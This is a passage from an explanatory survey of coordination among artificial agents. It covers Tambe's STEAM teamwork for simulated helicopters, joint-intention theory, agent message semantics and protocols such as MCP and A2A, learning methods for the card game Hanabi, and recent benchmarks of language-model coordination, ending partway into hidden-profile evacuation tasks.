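Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative to the reflective oracle, a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. Their agents also treat their own choices as evidence about agents like themselves. Suppose Ann plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. If she cooperates, she can expect her copy to cooperate too, so she does better than if both defect. In a Nash equilibrium both would defect, because each takes the other's choice as given. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which choice is rational, and better prediction does not settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that the copy will do whatever Ann does.

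## Joint intentions and agent messages in a simulated helicopter company

In 1995 and 1996, the computer scientist Milind Tambe and colleagues took part in military training simulations with a company of up to eight attack helicopters. A separate program piloted each helicopter. Each pilot had a detailed plan for its own part of the mission and rules for sending particular messages, such as a scout's report that it had scouted the battle position. Unlike Ann and Bob in the tiger problem, the pilots could talk to each other, but they still failed as a team. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists nine failures, including these:

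- The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and flew off while they were still at base.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not tell the others, so the company planned an unnecessary detour.
- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

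Tambe first tried adding a rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions became more complex, because the pilots' programs did not represent anything as a team activity. A pilot's plan listed fighting the enemy in the same way as hiding its own helicopter, although the whole company had to start and stop fighting together.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Tambe's solution builds on a theory of agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions, known as BDI agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain the three components using an air traffic system that was then on trial at Sydney airport:

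- **Beliefs** are the system's information about its surroundings, such as the wind, which it has to piece together from a few aircraft's reports. They can be false, for example if a sensor is less accurate than the designer assumed.
- **Desires** are its objectives, which may conflict. It may not be possible to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also making the best use of the runway.
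- **Intentions** are the courses of action it has chosen.

An agent with intentions keeps its plan until something important changes. This is a compromise between working out the best action from its beliefs and desires at every step and never reconsidering. Constant recalculation leaves less time to act, and the wind may change during the calculation. An agent that never reconsiders will carry out plans that no longer work. Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by what can make them drop a plan. A single-minded agent responds to new beliefs, and an open-minded one also responds to new desires. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its plan.

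### Giving up a goal as a team

An agent acting alone can drop a goal as soon as it believes that it has achieved it or never will. A team member who does this may leave the others behind, as happened to the helicopter company. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers, A and B. B does not know the way home, so A drives ahead to lead him. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. This arrangement doesn't stop A from speeding off if he realizes that he doesn't know the way either. Even if neither gives up, B may have to pull over with car trouble, and A may drive on, thinking that B now knows the way. B may therefore be reluctant to pull over at all.

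Levesque and colleagues reject their first definition, which treats the team as a single agent that keeps its goal until the members mutually believe that they have achieved it or that it is impossible. If one member discovers on his own that the goal is impossible, there is no mutual belief yet, so the definition would require him to keep pursuing a goal he believes is impossible.

They therefore define a *weak goal*. An agent has p as a weak goal if one of the following is true:

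- It does not believe that p is true yet, and wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and wants this to become mutually believed.
- It believes that p will never be true, and wants this to become mutually believed.

Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* p if:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both want p to become true.
3. They continue to mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

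A goal becomes irrelevant when the reason for it disappears, for example because headquarters cancels the mission.

Whoever first discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must therefore make this a mutual belief, usually by telling the others. The joint persistent goal ends at that discovery, because one member no longer wants p, but the commitment to inform the others remains. Each member can rely on being told, so it can keep working even if it suspects that another has given up. In the convoy, B has to signal when he knows the way, and A assumes that B is still following until B signals.

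### How STEAM coordinates a team

In 1997 Tambe built these ideas into STEAM (a "Shell for Teamwork"), a set of 283 general rules that each pilot runs alongside its knowledge of flying and fighting. An activity in STEAM can belong to one pilot, a subteam or the whole company. Before a team activity begins, the leader broadcasts a request and every member confirms, so the pilot that processed its orders early would now wait for the others.

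Each pilot keeps a list of its own beliefs and another list, the team state, of what it takes to be mutually believed. When a pilot comes to believe something that is a reason to end a team activity and is not yet in the team state, STEAM has the pilot consider broadcasting it. For example, before flying home, the commander would tell the company that the fight was over.

STEAM also represents how an activity depends on its members. For example, waiting for a scout's report requires both a scout and a group that waits. If the scout crashes, the others conclude that the activity has failed and look for a replacement. If nobody can take over, they return to base.

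### When a message is worth its cost

Broadcasting everything would take up radio time and computing power, and could be dangerous near an enemy. A STEAM pilot therefore compares what it would cost the team to send a message with what it would cost to stay silent. Silence does harm only if the others do not already know, so the pilot should send the message if

chance that the others do not know × cost of miscoordination > cost of the message.

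Suppose miscoordination would cost 50 and a message costs 5. If there is a 0.3 chance that the others do not know, silence costs 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, so the pilot should speak. If the chance is only 0.05, silence costs 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and the pilot should say nothing. The break-even point is a chance of 0.1. (These numbers are only an illustration, since STEAM itself uses "low", "medium" and "high".)

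In clear weather, the pilots do not announce that they have reached a point on their route, because the others can probably see this and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because a misunderstanding could be disastrous. If the penalty for a misunderstanding were 500 instead of 50, a 0.05 chance of one would be enough to justify the message.

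A pilot may also be unsure whether a tank really threatens the mission, and a false alarm has a cost of its own. The rule then becomes

chance that the threat is real × chance that the others do not know × cost of miscoordination > cost of the message + chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 10. With the other numbers from the first example, the left side is 7.5 and the right side is 10, so the pilot should not call off the flight. It can instead report a possible threat, which is less useful to the team but avoids the penalty for a false alarm.

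STEAM models teammates' beliefs very simply. It assumes that teammates in the same place can see whatever the pilot sees, whereas an interactive POMDP would calculate a probability for everything each teammate might have seen and concluded. The simplification seems reasonable for teams of up to 16 helicopters, where the full calculation would be infeasible.

Tambe compared STEAM with a cautious team that announced everything and a reckless team that sent messages only when a mistake would be very damaging. The cautious team completed its missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM. With more than six helicopters, it could no longer run in real time on the available computer. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a second type of mission, escorting troop transports, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages but failed when the transports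 arrived late at the meeting point.

Pilots using STEAM sent fewer messages when everyone could hear the orders sent to the commander, and more in poor visibility, when they announced each point on their route. The transport mission used all 283 of STEAM's rules unchanged, and a team of simulated soccer players used 110 of them.

### How close STEAM comes to the best policy

These tests did not show how much better a team could have done. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, calculated this for a mission with two helicopters. An escort and a transport fly toward the same destination, with an enemy radar unit somewhere on the way. The escort can destroy the radar. The transport has to fly close to the ground at half speed until it knows the radar is destroyed. It may notice this itself, or the escort can tell it. Pynadath and Tambe varied how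 easily the transport could notice and the penalty for sending a message, each from 0 to 1.

Pynadath and Tambe compared several policies with a "locally optimal" one. Under this policy, when the escort destroys the radar, it decides whether to speak by averaging over the possible outcomes with and without the message. The table shows how much reward the other policies lose relative to it. STEAM appears twice because they tried two settings for the cost of miscoordination.

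| Escort's policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell the transport | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell the transport | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling the transport is worst when the message cost is high and the transport would have noticed anyway. STEAM avoids most such mistakes, but for any given message cost and visibility it either always sends the message or never does. The best decision also depends on where the transport is, because even a high-cost message may be worth sending if most of the route is still ahead.

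The globally optimal policy, which can send the message at any time, was better than the locally optimal one by only 0.011 on average, and it took more than 150 minutes to compute, while the locally optimal policy took less than five seconds. Under this globally optimal policy, if the transport is likely to notice the radar's destruction, the escort waits one step and checks how far the transport has moved. If the transport is still flying slowly, the escort concludes that it hasn't noticed and sends the message. The search found this strategy without anyone programming the escort to infer the transport's beliefs from its behaviour.

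In many cases the locally optimal policy sends less than one message on average, so the transport sometimes never learns that the radar is gone. The team then does better on average without always reaching mutual belief, which the theory of joint intentions requires its members to pursue. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that mutual belief is worth pursuing only when it improves the team's results.

They also show how much communication can simplify planning. If messages are impossible or carry a penalty, finding the best policy for a team is in general NEXP-complete, which rules out any fast algorithm that always works. If messages carry no penalty, the agents can share every observation and plan as if they were a single agent, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete, like an ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of moves.

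### Assuming that messages arrive

The generals could not reach common knowledge by unreliable messenger, and helicopters that must reach mutual belief by radio could face the same difficulty. All three works avoid it by making assumptions about communication. Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that this is common knowledge, so every message works like the announcement to the muddy children.

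STEAM's rule for when agents should communicate also assumes that messages arrive reliably, but a lost message caused one of the nine original failures. Two companies were accidentally using the same radio channels, a commander's first message did not get through, and the company waited indefinitely. In STEAM, the leader repeats the request if the members do not confirm in time. Tambe leaves the general problem of unreliable channels to future work.

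Mutual belief is easier to achieve than common knowledge because it can be false. After broadcasting a fact, a STEAM pilot adds it to its team state. If somebody missed the message, the team state is wrong, and the pilot may not find out until the error causes a problem. The generals would not accept this risk, but a helicopter company can weigh it alongside other risks and repeat the message if the stakes are high enough.

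Levesque and colleagues also mention a way to end a joint goal when the members cannot agree on whether they have achieved it. The members can decide in advance that the goal becomes irrelevant on a certain date. If they share a clock, they will mutually believe on that date that the goal has lapsed, without sending any further messages.

### What a message commits its sender to

STEAM's pilots all run the same rules, so a pilot that hears a warning about a tank can assume the sender believes it. Agents built by different organizations first have to agree on what their messages mean. KQML, a language for agents from the early 1990s, labels each message with a type such as "ask" or "tell", as Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents developed KQML's successor and made its library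 of message types a standard (FIPA, 2002).

FIPA's language defines each type by when an agent may send it and what the sender hopes to achieve. For "inform", the definition is roughly as follows:

- **Precondition.** The sender believes φ, and does not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about whether φ is true.
- **Intended effect.** The receiver believes φ.

The receiver can still doubt the sender. Even if the receiver believes φ, the sender may not know this, so the intended effect is only a first step toward mutual belief.

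The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to basing the meaning of messages on what agents privately believe. In *Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1998) noted that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate. He proposed focusing on agents' social interaction instead of their internal representations. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) wrote that the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents "cannot be uniformly determined". An outsider therefore cannot test whether an agent is following a standard based on them.

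Suppose a scout built by another manufacturer reports no tanks at the battle position, and the helicopter company finds some there. Under the FIPA definition, the scout broke the rules only if it didn't believe its own report. To find out, an investigator would have to look inside its program, which may not contain anything that clearly counts as a belief.

The alternative is to define a message by the public commitment it creates. The report commits the scout to there being no tanks, so if there are tanks, the scout has violated its commitment, whatever it believed. If the scout promises to report by noon, anyone with a record of the messages and a clock can check whether it kept its promise. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) describes how later researchers turned this idea into "commitment machines", which specify a protocol by what the participants are committed to instead of by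 a fixed order of messages. A customer could then pay before or after the goods arrive, as long as both sides keep their commitments.

Public commitments are better suited to settling disputes than to predicting behaviour. A scout that makes a false report violates the same commitment whether it is mistaken or lying, but a teammate predicting its next move needs to know what it believes. Definitions based on belief cause much less trouble in a team like STEAM's, because the designer can inspect every pilot's list of beliefs. Commitments seem the better choice between independent organizations, though they still require a record of what was promised, and the parties' records may conflict.

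### What current protocols leave to the receiver

Agents built from language models now use a new generation of protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools and data, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Neither defines its messages by what the sender believes:

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What a request specifies | A tool and the inputs for it | A task for another agent, in text or structured data |
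| What the answer specifies | The tool's output, or an error | The task's status, such as "working" or "completed", and any results |
| Where the state is | Not tied to a connection since the 2026 revision, so any copy of a server can handle any request | On the server, so the client can disconnect and return later |
| What the receiver has to judge | Whether the output is correct and still up to date | Whether the other agent really did the task, and how it knows |

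The entries on state follow Liu, who also mentions work on linking commitment protocols to A2A. "Completed" looks like the report that ends a joint persistent goal, but A2A does not make the sender responsible for making sure everyone affected by the task knows it is finished. An orchestrating agent could receive the report while other agents keep working on the same task, so the designer has to add a rule like STEAM's.

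Sander and colleagues classify nine current protocols by whom an agent communicates with, what a message can contain, what state the protocol keeps, how agents find each other and how flexible the message formats are. None of these five features concerns what the sender must believe or what it commits to. The protocols instead let differently built programs exchange messages.

The receiver therefore has to decide what to believe, and language models do not always do this well. Liu gave one model questions together with incorrect answers from another source. When the model could not check these answers, it adopted them 54.2% of the time if it saw them before answering and 31.6% of the time if it had already committed to its own answer. When it could check fully, the rate was 4.2% even if it saw the incorrect answer first. The experiment had 1,908 trials, but Liu treats the results as exploratory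 because the limit on tool use failed a preregistered check. The prompts also differed in length, which may explain part of the difference between 54.2% and 31.6%. Still, the ability to check made a large difference, and neither protocol guarantees that a receiver can check.

### Adding explicit beliefs to language-model teams

Language models can also keep written lists of beliefs, as STEAM's pilots do. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests whether such lists help three agents supply a simulated city with food, medicine and security. Each agent handles one resource, and a district's health falls if it runs short of any resource. The agents take turns moving or delivering supplies and write their observations and plans to a shared memory.

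The experiment had four versions. In one, each agent also wrote down privately what it expected the others to do. In another, it wrote down its own beliefs about the situation. A program translated these beliefs into logic and checked them for contradictions, and the agent had up to three attempts to correct them. A third version included both lists, and a fourth included neither.

The results depended on the model. GPT-4o did well in all four versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, improved with both lists. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it listed only its expectations about the others, and worse when it also had to list its own beliefs. Kostka and Chudziak found that weaker models often predicted the others' actions wrongly, which led to miscoordination. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, and all the models are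 now old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models would benefit.

Even with better models, the logical check could also miss false beliefs, because it looks for contradictions among an agent's beliefs and a false belief may be consistent with the others. If the food agent wrongly believes that the medicine agent is on its way to a district, its beliefs can pass the check while the district runs out of medicine.

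## Public beliefs in the card game Hanabi

Players of the card game Hanabi can say very little to each other, unlike Tambe's helicopter pilots, who could radio any message worth sending. A good Hanabi team therefore also has to communicate through its moves. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence because it depends heavily on working out what teammates believe and intend.

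Two to five players form a single team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. It scores a point for every card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Players hold their cards facing outward and see every hand but their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

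- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card and draws a new one, and the team gets a token back.
- **Play.** The player adds a card to the stacks. If it is not the next card in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives.

A team that loses all three lives scores zero under the official rules, although many researchers still count the cards it played. Completing a stack also returns a hint token. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, but telling players the colour and rank of all 25 useful cards separately would take 50. One hint can cover several cards, but the most useful hints often concern only one card.

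### What a move reveals

Suppose a small deck has only red and blue cards, with three 1s and two 2s in each colour. Bob holds one card, which Ann can see. They have agreed on a convention in which Ann tells Bob the card's rank if it is red, and discards a card of her own if it is blue. The table shows the probabilities for an onlooker who sees neither hand.

| Bob's card | Before Ann's move | She says "1", without the convention | She says "1", with the convention | She discards a red card, with the convention |
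|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Blue 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

What a move reveals depends on what the player would have done if the cards had been different. Ann's hint mentions only the rank of Bob's card, but it also reveals the colour to everyone who knows the convention. A discard would reveal the colour to them too, even though it isn't about Bob's card. If Ann's rule had been to give this hint whatever the colour of the card, the hint would have revealed only the rank.

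With the right convention, one hint can tell four players what to do. HatBot, one of the hand-written programs that Bard and colleagues describe, plays in teams of five. Each teammate has four cards and can play or discard any of them, so there are eight possible recommendations, which HatBot numbers from 0 to 7. Suppose the best recommendations for its four teammates are 3, 5, 0 and 6, which add up to 14 and leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. There are also eight kinds of hint, since HatBot can choose any of four teammates and either colour or rank, and it gives the one that stands for 6. The first teammate sees the other three hands, works out that their numbers add up to 11, and concludes that its own must be 3, the only number that would leave a remainder of 6. The other three work out their numbers in the same way. Another program that uses this kind of code averaged 24.89 points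 with five players.

People also read meaning into moves without agreeing on a code. Suppose the white 2 is the only 2 the team can play, and Ann tells Carol that she has a 2. Carol's card is actually the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, can see that she will mistake her card for the white 2 and play it. Ann's hint makes sense only if Bob holds the red 1 and should play it first. Human players call this a finesse, and it gets two cards played for one hint token.

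### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of inference into a method for training agents. It relies on a public belief, which is the probability distribution over the hidden cards that follows from what all the agents have observed in common. In Hanabi, this includes the cards on the table, the hints and everyone's moves. Each turn has four steps:

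1. Every agent computes the public belief. They all use the same observations and the same algorithm, so they get the same result.
2. From the public belief, every agent derives the same rule for the player whose turn it is. The rule gives a move for each hand that this player might see opposite.
3. The player looks at the actual hand and makes the move that the rule gives for it.
4. Every agent removes the hands for which the rule gives a different move, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

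A move works like a public announcement that the player sees one of the hands for which the rule prescribes that move. If the move is a hint, its literal content removes further hands. In the small example, the public belief is the onlooker's, and step 4 removes the blue cards when Ann gives a hint.

A neural network supplies the rules, and training adjusts it to favor rules that lead to high scores. To discover good conventions, the agents have to try out new rules at random. But if Ann chose her moves at random, Bob could learn little from them. Foerster and colleagues solve this by giving all the agents the same random seed, so that they all draw the same random rule and each still knows exactly what the others' moves mean.

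The public belief also avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs. In the tiger problem, Ann had to estimate what Bob believed, and a more sophisticated Ann would also have had to estimate what he believed about her. In Hanabi, Bob's belief is the public belief narrowed down by the cards he can see in Ann's hand. Ann doesn't know those cards, but she can calculate what Bob believes for each hand she might hold, and he can do the same for her. The public belief and the rule are common knowledge, so agents can derive beliefs at every depth from them instead of storing each one separately. This requires every agent to know the others' rules exactly, which is easy to arrange only for agents that train together.

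Calculating the public belief exactly is impossible, because two players can start with about 62 trillion combinations of hands. Foerster and colleagues instead store a separate distribution for each card and adjust these distributions approximately for the number of copies of each card left. They estimate the effect of each move from a sample of hands, 3,000 during training and 20,000 in the final test.

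The agents averaged 24.17 points in two-player games (counting the cards played before a team lost its last life) and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. FireFlower, the best hand-written program for two players, averaged 23.37. Similar agents whose beliefs used only hints and card counts, but whose network could remember earlier moves, averaged 23.92. Explicit inference from moves added only a quarter of a point, though there was little left to gain so close to the maximum.

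About 40% of the agents' information about the hidden cards came through conventions. In one easily recognized convention, a hint about red or yellow meant that the other player's newest card was playable, and the other player responded by playing it more than 80% of the time.

### Playing with strangers

Nothing about the game makes red a natural signal for "play your newest card". Agents from another training run might use blue instead, or give red the opposite meaning. Researchers therefore distinguish between self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play with agents from separate training runs. When Bard and colleagues mixed learning agents from different runs, the teams scored only slightly above zero.

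In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested 12 agents they had trained with a related method, the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent gave a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, Other-Play, renames the colours at random during training, separately for each player. A convention that gives red a special meaning then stops working, because one player's red may be the other's green. This raised the average cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict which cards were playable. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, again counting the cards played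 before a loss.

Other-Play doesn't prevent every arbitrary convention. One agent trained with it used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and renaming the colours doesn't change that convention.

### How Off-Belief Learning avoids arbitrary conventions

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a smaller game. Ann sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns them half a point. Before he decides, Ann can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and earn 1 point.

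Agents that train together learn to use the light and earn 10 points. But "on" comes to mean cat in some training runs and dog in others, so when Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs lost 10 points. Agents that haven't trained together do better by removing the wall, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points without any convention.

Off-Belief Learning finds this solution by having each agent interpret its partner's *past* moves as if a random player had made them, while expecting its partner's *future* moves to be good. A random player would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light and declines to guess. Ann therefore expects half a point from signalling, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall, and she removes the wall. If she also expected Bob's future moves to be random, removing the wall would earn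 about −4.8 on average, and she would end the game instead.

In Hanabi, an agent of this kind learns from a hint about green only that the card is green, as in the table's column without the convention. Its belief about how its partner chose the hint is false, but every agent trained this way has the same belief. Hu and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in training, the method leads to a single policy.

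The method can then reintroduce conventions gradually. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, which gives hints because they are useful. Each higher level likewise interprets moves as those of the level below. Since each level starts from the one below, separate training runs should arrive at much the same conventions. The table gives average scores in two-player games. Clone Bot is a program that imitates human players.

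| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The comparison is not exact because the first row comes from the 2020 agents, which used different networks. Still, level 1 earns almost 21 points without any conventions, so conventions add about three points. The scores in the last column are much lower than the cross-play scores because people have conventions that these agents never learned. Good cross-play still requires developers to agree on a training method in advance, though not on the conventions themselves.

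### Language models at the Hanabi table

Language models scored low at Hanabi in a 2025 test, even though their training data covers the game and its human conventions, which might be expected to help them play with strangers. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama and Qwen models, in five-player games. DeepSeek-R1 did best, scoring 30 on a 100-point scale, or about 7.5 out of 25. GPT-4.1 scored 28.56 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.47.

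For each hint, the hinter wrote down its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret it, and the receiver wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then judged how well the interpretation matched the reason and the prediction. Receivers' success at recognizing the reason correlated with game scores at 0.76, while hinters' success at predicting the interpretation correlated at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on models' ability to interpret a partner's intent. The correlations are weak evidence for that advice, because they come from only 14 models and the stronger models tend to be better at everything.

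A model's Hanabi score depends heavily on how the test is set up. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in games with two to five players, and the best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in their two-player games but had scored 6 on an earlier benchmark.

Another prompt gave each model a list of the colours and ranks that each card could still have, advice on strategy, and instructions to calculate probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, but nearly all the models without extended reasoning did worse. In a smaller test with Grok-3-mini, the lists helped only when the prompt also told the model to calculate with them. An agent may therefore fail to use the literal part of the public belief even when the prompt includes it.

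### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether two copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Each copy plays someone with a profession, and both have to pick the same word from a list of four. A baker and a chemist, for example, might see "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". The first two words each suit one player, the third loosely suits both, and the last is a common word unrelated to either. Both players know exactly who knows whose profession.

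| Who knows the other's profession | Word they should choose | How often they both chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | The one that suits both | Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always, most models less than half the time |
| Only the first player | The second player's | Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always, most models 20–30% of the time |
| Neither player | The unrelated one | Most models 10–30% of the time with a prompt to consider the other's knowledge, and almost never without it |

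Coordination fell as the players had to account for what the other did not know. When only the first player knew both professions, that player often chose a word the second had no reason to pick. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in the last condition unless prompted to think about the other player's knowledge.

That condition is arguably also harder because a baker who doesn't know that the other player is a chemist has no obvious way to tell that "house" is neutral and "molecule" is not. But Rocca and colleagues found that most failures came from players choosing the word for their own profession, which is a mistake whether or not they know the other player's profession.

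The test consisted of 1,260 games with 14 models. Two were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the other 12 were open models with at most 31 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Pairs of different models

In November 2026, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models on nine small coordination problems, including the game with the cat and the dog. Some agents chose one action at a time. Others wrote a program for both roles, and the researchers then paired one program's first player with another's second player. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs, with these average scores on four of the problems:

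| Problem | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best convention | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good conventions | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In the first game, some programs listed cat before dog and on before off, so they used "on" for cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they used "off" for cat. Alphabetical order worked much better in the last game, where almost all the programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2. An arbitrary convention is safe if everyone finds the same one obvious, but the models were poor at judging when that was the case. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no real reason to prefer either meaning of the light, then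 switched it on for cat. GPT-5.2 called the opposite meaning natural and guessed dog.

GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It had removed the wall about 75% of the time when choosing one action at a time, but only about 5% of the time with this information. It now always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw, so the signal was useless even to a copy.

These results look worse than those of Ramesh and colleagues, who found that a pair of different models usually scored between the two models' self-play scores. Differences between the games probably explain much of the gap. A Hanabi hint is useful even when taken literally, while the light means nothing without a convention. Models can do well when the words or pictures themselves suggest an answer. In another game, where one player showed a card to help the other guess a target card, models that chose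 one action at a time matched human players.

Hayler and colleagues tested some newer models only on the game with the cat and the dog. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5's rate of removing the wall rose from 0% to 74%, and Grok 4.5's rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate reached only 11%. None of the studies covered GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

Agents scored higher when they shared a short instruction to avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one and any division of roles they could just as well reverse. With this instruction, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 removed the wall and earned 5 points in each of its five games, compared with an average of about 3.3 without it. The instruction was much less helpful to agents that wrote programs.

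The instruction also discouraged useful conventions. In the ten-round game, two players can spend the first round or two establishing what a signal means and then use it for the rest. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, choosing one action at a time, averaged 95.8 points this way. With the instruction, they took the safe option in every round and earned 50. Off-Belief Learning has the same weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random cannot notice that a convention has formed.

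## Language-model teams in which each agent holds part of the evidence

Hanabi's rules limit what players can tell each other. Language-model agents on a team can usually communicate freely, but they often still leave out facts their teammates need.

Psychologists use the hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, to study the same failure in people. A group has to choose one of several options. All the members receive a set of shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives private facts, and the right option becomes clear only when the members combine them. Nobody tells the members which facts are private.

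According to *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis covering 25 years of experiments found that groups of people talked much more about facts every member knew than about private ones. Groups with private facts were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Shared facts come up more partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a shared fact has a 76% chance of coming up and a private one only 30%.

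### Choosing where to evacuate

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for language models. In one of them, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. They share seven facts, and each has one private fact:

| Destination | Shared facts | Private facts |
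|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge over the river leads there. Its hotels are ready, with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. It offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck. |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | None |

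North Hill looks like the worst choice from the shared facts, and no single private fact changes this. Agent 1 knows that the river is high, but the bridge is still above water. Agent 2 knows that more water is coming, but not that the river has almost reached the bridge. Agent 3 knows that a truck was heading to a tunnel, which alone is no reason to avoid the tunnel, and agent 4 doesn't know where the truck is.

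Partial sharing isn't enough either. If only agents 1 and 2 compare their facts, they will rule out West City and probably choose East Town. All four facts together leave only the driveway to North Hill. The group therefore has distributed knowledge of the right answer from the start, but the agents have to work it out through discussion. This is difficult because agent 3 has little reason to mention the truck unless it considers that another agent may know what happened to it.

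### How well teams did

Li and colleagues wrote three of the 65 tasks themselves and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share.

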